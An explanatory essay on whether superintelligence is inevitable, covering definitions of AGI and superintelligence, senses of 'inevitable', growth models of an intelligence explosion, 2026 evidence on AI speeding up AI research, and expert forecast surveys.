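# Whether superintelligence is inevitable, and how that assumption shapes AI policy

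## What does it mean to call superintelligence inevitable?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind, reports that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach the step before it, human-level AI, within the next decade. Fernando Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) describes a widespread assumption that superintelligence will follow, which he thinks is false. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, attributes the idea to technology "prophets" who present themselves as the only people able to keep the public safe from their own creations.

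Whether a government believes superintelligence is inevitable affects its policy. A government that expects superintelligence whatever it does will prepare for it or try to develop it first. One that thinks it can prevent superintelligence can also try to do so, and one that doubts it will ever arrive may prefer to focus on the AI already in use. But "inevitable" can mean several things here, and "superintelligence" has no agreed definition either.

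### Superintelligence, AGI and deep learning

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general definition of a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). Bostrom left open how engineers might build one and whether it would be conscious.

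Breadth does most of the work in that definition. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because it was superhuman in a single domain. The same test excludes AI systems that have since done much more. The group's list of recent AI results includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. A system could do both and still fall short of superintelligence, because it would have to do as well almost everywhere else. (This is also far narrower than the sense in US federal documents, where "Super Intelligence" has been the term for all AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

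Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, a habit that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises for obscuring what would happen once AGI exists. The paper also cautions that distinguishing levels of AI does not establish that one must lead to the next.

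Deep learning is a method for building AI, while AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. Engineers build a network of simple units in many layers, show it a very large number of examples, and adjust the connections between units after each error until the network's output improves. The network learns what a cat looks like from the examples, without anyone writing rules for it. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015), traced the learning algorithms to the 1980s, when computers could simulate only a few hundred units with one layer between input and output. More layers let a network learn more abstract features. Today's leading AI models are built with deep learning, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require that method.

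Researchers disagree about where AGI ends and superintelligence begins, partly because they compare machines with different people. For AGI, Genewein and colleagues use the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. For superintelligence, Good used the cleverest individual, while the DeepMind group requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. A machine that equalled a human expert at everything, but exceeded none, would fall between the standards for AGI and superintelligence, though Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

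Machine abilities are also uneven, or "jagged" in the field's jargon. Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognition into ten areas worth ten points each and scored two models, both now well out of date. GPT-5, from 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57 out of 100. This unevenness makes it hard to divide AI progress into neat stages. By the time a system fixed its last weakness and qualified as AGI, it would be far above human level at many other things, so there may never be a time when AI is about as capable as a person across the board.

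The human benchmark also shifts, because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues give their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues would rather drop the scale. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they doubt that humans are general and propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, by contrast, argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

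Whether superintelligence is inevitable depends partly on how it is defined. A prediction that it will exist by 2035 could come true by Good's standard but not by DeepMind's, even if everyone agreed about what the machines can do.

### Some day, by a date, or whatever anyone does

Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable may mean that it will happen someday (the eventual sense), that it will happen by a stated year (the dated sense), or that nobody could stop it (the unpreventable sense). Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

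The eventual sense is the easiest to defend, which Borretti sees as its weakness. It covers the entire future of humanity, and on that timescale almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in the same sense, if only because of thermodynamics. No number of years without superintelligence could refute the claim, but it is still meaningful. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the more distant future is not always harder to predict. We may not know where a traveller will be after one hour, but still know that she will have reached her destination after five.

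Predicting that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date is riskier than predicting that it will arrive eventually. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but surprisingly accurate about the method: he expected a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement and handled ordinary language well. His error about the date is very weak evidence about whether superintelligence will ever arrive.

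Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can also be explicit about their uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This forecast is about timing and leaves open whether anyone could intervene.

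In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group reportedly believes that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. A claim that superintelligence is "unpreventable" therefore needs a date as well, because people may be able to prevent something for fifteen years even if they cannot prevent it for ever.

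Borretti mainly objects to people who start with one sense of "inevitable" and finish with another. They argue that humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent things around a million years from now, so we should build superintelligent AI today. The premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to die this afternoon. Reaching that conclusion requires extra premises, for example that a rival will build it soon regardless and that it matters who is first. The million-year premise does not support these claims, which are about the near future and what other people would do.

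Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Somebody might hold, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Borretti denies both claims, mainly because so few companies, people and countries can advance the frontier of AI that governments could regulate them.

Adding a number of years helps because it turns an untestable claim into one that can be checked after ten years. But superintelligence might well arrive within ten years simply because nobody tries to stop it. In that case, "10-inevitable" would look true in the dated sense but be false in the sense Borretti cares about. His essay ends by contrasting human action with sunrises and conservation laws. That contrast is fair, but people's choices can be quite predictable without being forced.

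### What the technological completion conjecture says

The most careful statement of the eventual sense of "inevitable" is Bostrom's 2009 "technological completion conjecture". He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom uses an analogy to explain why this might be so. A large box represents every capability that some possible technology could provide, and sand represents research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which piles grow first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Even a neglected capability eventually comes within reach, because researchers find an indirect route to it or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny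 effort.

Suppose that superintelligence is physically possible and counts as one of these capabilities. The conjecture then implies that superintelligence will be developed if research continues. It does not imply that research will continue, let alone that nobody could stop it.

A defender of inevitability can reasonably object to that reply, however, because the condition concerns science and technology in general. Almost everyone who wants to stop superintelligence wants other research to continue. If the conjecture is right, a ban on superintelligence research alone will eventually fail, because progress in other fields will keep making superintelligence easier to build.

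But the conjecture assumes that selective bans eventually fail, so it can't serve as evidence that they do. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort never succeeds. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research continues. Advocates of lasting restraint hope to bring about the second exception, so whether it ever happens is a question for history and politics. The conjecture also sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of centuries. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

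### Likely and preventable are different quantities

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 90 per cent if nobody restrains its development, and at 20 per cent if the major powers restrain it together. Many people would call superintelligence inevitable on the basis of the first figure. But the second figure means the analyst thinks coordinated restraint would probably prevent it until at least 2050.

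A survey that asks only how likely superintelligence is by 2050 can hide disagreement about how much restraint would lower that probability. Consider an analyst who puts the probability at 90 per cent without restraint and 20 per cent with it. If r is the chance that restraint happens, the analyst's overall probability is 0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r, or 0.9 − 0.7r. If the analyst gives restraint a 10 per cent chance, the result is 83 per cent. A colleague who also gives restraint a 10 per cent chance, but puts superintelligence at 84 per cent without it and 74 per cent with it, would give the same answer, despite thinking that restraint would lower the probability by 10 percentage points rather than 70.

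Even if superintelligence would probably not be built under coordinated restraint, it may not be preventable in practice, because governments might be unable to organise that restraint. People who call superintelligence unstoppable sometimes mean that some developers would evade a ban, and sometimes that governments will never enact one. Better enforcement would address only the first problem.

The choice of year matters here too. Both probabilities may be small over the next few months, and under the completion conjecture both approach 100 per cent over ten thousand years of continued science. The gap between them, which is how much restraint can lower the probability, is likely to be widest somewhere in between.

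### Inventing something new and spreading what exists

Some of the AI developments that people call inevitable are less speculative than superintelligence. An unsigned essay posted on Tumblr on 14 February 2015, *Deep learning, deep knowledge, and super-intelligence*, drew this contrast and focused on a more immediate prospect. Eighteen days earlier, the blogger Tim Urban had published the second part of *The AI Revolution*, a long popular essay that presented superintelligence as leading to human immortality or extinction.

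Computers could by then recognise objects about as well as people could, and were improving at speech. The writer expected somebody to use such software on existing recordings and link the results to financial, work and medical records, and called the resulting picture of a person's life "deep knowledge". Many people believed that deep learning and deep knowledge would inevitably lead to superintelligence. The writer called deep learning and deep knowledge inevitable, but said they did not know whether superintelligence was.

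The essay never states the principle behind this sorting, but its examples suggest a distinction between invention and diffusion, the spread of an existing technique. Superintelligence needs an invention that nobody has made. Deep learning already worked in 2015, and deep knowledge mostly needed cheaper computing and access to files that institutions already held. Forecasting diffusion means asking about costs, incentives and law, usually with a trend to look at, while forecasting an invention means guessing whether someone will overcome an unknown obstacle.

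Genewein and colleagues similarly separate falling costs from advances in capability. They estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. These trends could slow, but if they continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become common, even if the best models never improved.

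Invention and spread are not fully separate. The 2015 writer noted that a speech system trained on American voices might have a very hard time with a South African, and that nobody knew how to make it adapt without retraining, so some of the spread depended on inventions still to come. Even the person who called deep knowledge inevitable did not mean it in every sense, since the same essay asks for "very significant restraints" on who may obtain and use it. That request makes sense only if the ability to link records was bound to spread but people could still control its use.

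The writer advised working first on the problems that are certain, such as lost jobs and lost privacy. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that order, because an even chance of something enormous can deserve more attention than the certainty of something smaller. How likely the enormous outcome is depends first on whether continued research would produce superintelligence.

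## If AI research continues, is superintelligence technically bound to follow?

Superintelligence will probably follow if AI research continues, though "bound" is too strong. The technical case has three premises: intelligence is physically possible, since brains have it; machines can avoid the biological limits on brains; and AI can speed up AI research. The first two are enough for a decent argument that superintelligence will arrive eventually. The third mostly affects how soon, and people disagree about it far more.

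### Brains, and machines without their limits

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, less than a typical incandescent light bulb. If its intelligence comes from physical processes, then some arrangements of matter are intelligent, and no known law of physics restricts intelligence to living cells. Engineers would not need to copy the brain, just as they did not need to copy birds to build aircraft.

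This argument only reaches human-level intelligence. Extending it to superintelligence requires that brains fall well short of what physics allows, and there are good reasons to think they do. The birth canal limits a brain's size, and food limits its energy supply. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the top firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second, compared with about 2 billion cycles a second for a processor of the time. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. These ratios don't convert directly into intelligence, because a brain does a vast number of things at once, but they suggest a lot of room for improvement.

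Copying may matter more than speed. Training a human expert takes decades, and the next expert has to start from nothing. A trained AI model is a file, so a company that has one expert model can run as many copies as its computers can handle. The DeepMind group's standard for superintelligence refers to 30,000 experts working for ten years, which is 300,000 years of work. If 30,000 copies of an expert-level model each ran at ten times human speed, they would do that much work in one year. The copies would share the same blind spots, and no organisation gets full value from 30,000 workers, so the comparison somewhat overstates what the copies could do. Still, human-level AI could become superhuman this way without any new idea about intelligence.

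Some philosophers deny that machines can reach even human-level intelligence. In the 1960s J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas argued that people can see that the statement is true, so their minds are not such systems. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about anything as complicated as their own mind. A machine could also outperform people at nearly everything and still be unable to prove its own Gödel statement. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that the brain is too complex to model mathematically. This is a serious objection to simulating a brain, but a weaker one to building a machine that works differently.

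Thorstad, the best-known recent sceptic about explosive AI progress, does not rely on either argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they would then rapidly go far beyond it.

### Could anyone find such a machine by training?

A superintelligent machine might be possible but too hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and AI companies search by a particular method, learning from data.

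Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues offered a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that this search is hopeless. They object to a field that treats human-like AI as a "short-term inevitability". In their proof, an imaginary engineer can use any learning method and as many examples as they like of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer must produce a program of limited size that, in new situations, behaves as a person might only somewhat more often than chance. The proof shows that a method which could always do this efficiently would also efficiently solve problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. As the situations become more complex, the time needed would grow so quickly that no realistic amount of computing could keep up.

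Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof requires the learner to handle a very wide range of possible patterns of behaviour, but real human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that any real learning system learns some patterns much more easily than others.

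Guerzhoy's objection seems right. If learning behaviour in general were intractable, learning to write fluent English should be too, but language models learned to do that years ago. The theorem shows only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern a mathematician could devise. A superintelligence wouldn't need such a method, and it wouldn't need to behave like a human as long as it got better results than humans do.

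### Vinge, Kurzweil and the habit of extrapolating

Most of the argument about timing goes back to Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. But the belief that technology accelerates towards a vertical limit is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

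Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made the first published claim that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, in 1983. Vinge thought we could be surer of the outcome than of the process that would produce it, which could not yet be predicted and was "not important". A 1993 paper for NASA was more specific, and named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and people's desire to get ahead of their rivals. (The last is about competition, and is a separate question from whether the technology works.)

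The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress is exponential overall, even though any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. As one technology levels off, a new one takes over and builds on those before it. Kurzweil calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and uses it to predict that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s.

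This describes twentieth-century computing hardware fairly well, but it has an obvious gap as a law, because each new S-curve depends on someone inventing the next technology, and past successes don't guarantee another. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge and Kurzweil with Bostrom, who makes the much more defensible claim that the outcome is likely rather than certain.

Thorstad gives an example of how such extrapolations fail. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to it that reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

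### A growth equation for the intelligence explosion

One equation is enough to show what the disagreement is about:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is AI ability, with today's level set to 1, and t is time in years. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly AI ability feeds back into AI progress.

The value of p depends on how quickly research gets harder and how far AI replaces human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard economic formula in which the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to S^λ·A^(−β). S is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of humans do all the research, S stays constant as A rises, so p = 1 − β, which is below 1. If AI does all the research and its effort rises in step with its ability, then p = 1 + λ − β. That exceeds 1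 when λ is larger than β, meaning that better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose k is 0.5 a year, so that ability starts out growing at a rate of 50 per cent a year whatever p is. Small differences in p then matter a great deal:

| Value of p | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.8 years | 9.3 years | 14.7 years |
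| 1.0 | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |

When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each tenfold gain comes sooner than the last. With p at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after exactly ten years. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

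Yet even at p = 0.8, ability grows a hundredfold in about fifteen years. An intelligence explosion is one route to superintelligence, so refuting it would not show that superintelligence is out of reach. Superintelligence would be out of reach only if progress stopped, or slowed to almost nothing, below the superhuman level. People on both sides often treat an argument about p as if it settled whether superintelligence will ever exist.

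### Do good ideas run out too fast?

The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, requires the growth of machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In the equation, p has to stay above 1 while A rises perhaps a thousandfold. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and wants extraordinary evidence for it.

The two philosophical defences that Thorstad examines do not supply it. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always design proportionately more intelligent systems, and cited the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person as evidence. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent, which means setting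 p at about 2. Ability then rises a thousandfold in under eighteen months. To justify the assumption, Bostrom pointed to computing capacity, which had doubled about every eighteen months, supposedly with roughly constant effort. But economists whom Thorstad cites found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

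Thorstad takes that figure as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. Another is drug research, where a billion dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. But the chip figure can support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity by about three million, while the effort needed rose only eighteenfold, or about the fifth root of that. If AI did the research, and its research ability grew even as fast as the fourth root of chip capacity, that ability would grow faster than the difficulty and p would exceed 1. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models that predict an explosion already include diminishing returns.

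The outcome then depends on how much each gain in computing improves research ability, and on this point Thorstad has a better argument. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, the increasing difficulty of research will easily outweigh the gains in ability.

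But whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess and Go, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent are growing exponentially, by a factor of about ten each time. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all measures of AI ability have this problem. No known unit of AI ability represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. This weakens Thorstad's evidence for linear growth and confident claims of exponential growth equally. It is also a reason not to read the A in the growth equation too literally.

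Thorstad's appeal to physical limits seems to me a weaker objection to superintelligence than to an endless intelligence explosion. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and chip factories cost billions. All growth of this kind eventually stops, but the question for superintelligence is whether it stops near human level. The human brain runs on 20 watts, which is hardly evidence that physics sets the limit there.

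### Experiments, computers and the last human tasks

The parts of a process that cannot be sped up limit how fast the whole can run. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the other tenth cannot be sped up at all. The whole algorithm can then run at most ten times as fast. Several parts of AI research may limit its speed in the same way.

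The most discussed bottleneck is compute, the computing power needed for experiments. Ten times as many ideas are of limited use if the computers can test no more of them than before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate of how well research labour can replace research compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and close to zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up its own improvement without many more chips. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is about zero.

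The two models disagree about as widely as two models can, and data on research compute and wages are limited. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods that work on small models reliably work on large ones, capable AI researchers can use less compute. But if only full-sized training runs reveal what works, progress has to wait for data centres to be built.

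Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the compute question aside and separates two ways AI might improve. It might get more efficient, doing more of the tasks it can already do per unit of compute, or more capable, taking over tasks that only humans could do before. The model treats research tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Efficiency gains alone therefore can't produce an intelligence explosion. If people still have to do a fixed share of the tasks, their labour limits the pace of research even if AI is infinitely fast.

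The need for physical inputs also slows progress. For science and technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* divides research effort into cognitive labour and physical inputs, and tentatively gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research spending. If physical inputs are held fixed, p falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + 0.7λ − β. An explosion is still possible, but it requires a smaller β.

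None of these bottlenecks has to be permanent, since people can build more data centres and AI can learn more tasks. They mostly affect how long superintelligence would take to arrive. If compute is the main constraint, the world could still reach superintelligence, about as fast as people can build chip factories and power stations.

### The evidence from 2026

Until recently, people argued about automated AI research mostly by analogy to research on drugs, crops and transistors. There is now some direct evidence, though it is imperfect.

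The most impressive result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

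The world's best mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for more than 160 years. The proof is strong evidence that deep learning can do more than rearrange what people already know, and that it need not level off below the best humans at abstract reasoning. But one proof, found with a mathematician's guidance, does not show that AI can reliably beat large teams of experts, even in mathematics. Superintelligence also requires breadth, and mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or human judgement.

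AI research itself is a better test of the explosion argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Performance varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

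Some arithmetic shows how much the remaining tasks matter. Imagine that all of a researcher's tasks take equally long, and that the ones an agent completes cost no time at all. At 23 per cent, the researcher works at most 1.3 times as fast as before. At 46 per cent the limit is still below 1.9 times. Another doubling, to 92 per cent, would raise it to 12.5 times. Most of the acceleration arrives with the last few tasks, so modest gains so far are compatible with very large ones soon, and also with a long wait if those last tasks prove hard. (Real research is messier, since people also work faster with an agent that gets only part of the way.)

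METR, an organisation that tests AI models, came closer to measuring the overall effect by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

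Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

- AI capabilities depend on both software and the compute used in training. If better software accounts for all of the speed-up, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before.
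- Software progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour again, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, although people don't judge their own productivity very reliably. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

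Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the step about compute. A company whose researchers have many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli's model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, and with this extra compute included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, the feedback from AI to AI progress is weaker than it looks, because some of the acceleration came from chips that the company had to buy and could run short of.

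Even taken at face value, one year of doubled progress does not show that p is above 1. A useful new tool that raised k once would also make progress jump to a faster rate, but the rate would then stay there. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see the rate keep rising. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, because a measurement at one point on a curve is weak evidence about the rest of it. The 2026 figures are much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but Thorstad was asking about growth over several orders of magnitude.

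The evidence is still a reason to expect faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The next measurement may not be clearer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

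### Physical work and judgement

All of this evidence comes from work that people do at a computer, and most of it from tasks with clear answers. Superintelligence, as defined here, only has to excel at cognitive tasks, so it would not need to do physical work such as laying bricks. But many cognitive tasks depend on facts that nobody can learn by thinking alone. However intelligent they are, medical researchers have to give patients a drug and wait to see its effects, and chip designers have to wait for a factory to make the chip. AI could choose better experiments, waste fewer of them, and perhaps simulate some. Nobody knows how much this would help, and a proof about prime numbers does not help us estimate it.

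A more direct gap is judgement that is hard to check, such as deciding which research programme deserves the next five years, whether a treaty will hold, or whom to put in charge of a hospital. It is more direct because it is plainly cognitive. AI companies have made their fastest progress on tasks where a computer can mark the answer right or wrong, since a model can then practise millions of times. Nobody can mark a decision about a treaty that way. Skill learned on checkable problems may carry over to the rest, as it partly does in people. If so, this gap will close without much special effort. Lorica considers it unclear how far METR's findings apply to more complex real-world work.

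If the skill does not carry over, the likely result for some years is AI far above human level in mathematics and programming but merely useful in politics or management. That would fall short of superintelligence, though it could still change the world greatly. It would not be safe to assume that progress would stop there, however. Human experts also learn judgement from slow and ambiguous feedback, and most of them are not very good at it, so a machine would only have to learn from it better than they do to surpass them.

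## How likely do forecasters think superintelligence is, and how soon?

Most experts who answer surveys expect AGI this century, typically around 2050, while several prominent researchers expect superintelligence by about 2030. The survey questions are mostly about AGI or something close to it, so the answers are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone could prevent it.

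### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with a sample of the US public and about 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's newest AGI forecasts, from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

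It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians like this is rough, but the correction is in the right direction.)

To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour and be commercially available. Oddly, this means a system that met the other requirements would not count if the laboratory that built it kept it for its own use, and a government could prevent "AGI" in this sense just by banning its sale.

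This is well short of superintelligence. The closest the panel came was forecasting how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave 35 per cent to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24 per cent to level 9 (agriculture) and 11 per cent to level 10 (the rise of humans). Superintelligence would probably end up at level 10, but it could exist for years before it had that much effect, so the 11 per cent is at best a very rough proxy.

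Forecasters also disagree more than the medians show. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts also disagreed on almost everything about 2035, including how capable the best AI would be.

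### Two questions, 69 years apart

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered the best-known survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. On another question, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

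These should be nearly the same event, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task better than people can do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to full automation also requiring economic deployment. But AI Impacts asked when jobs would become *automatable*, which depends only on what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. The gap is more likely due to wording, since "every task" sounds abstract, while "all occupations" makes people think of nurses and plumbers.

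Smaller changes in how the question is asked also affect the estimate. Some respondents had to give the chance of an event within a certain number of years, and others the year by which its chance would reach a certain level. Logically, both formats should produce the same curve of probability over time, but Sarma and colleagues note that framing effects of this kind can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years. Each respondent also gave only three points on the curve, so the 2047 estimate depends partly on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a full curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls.

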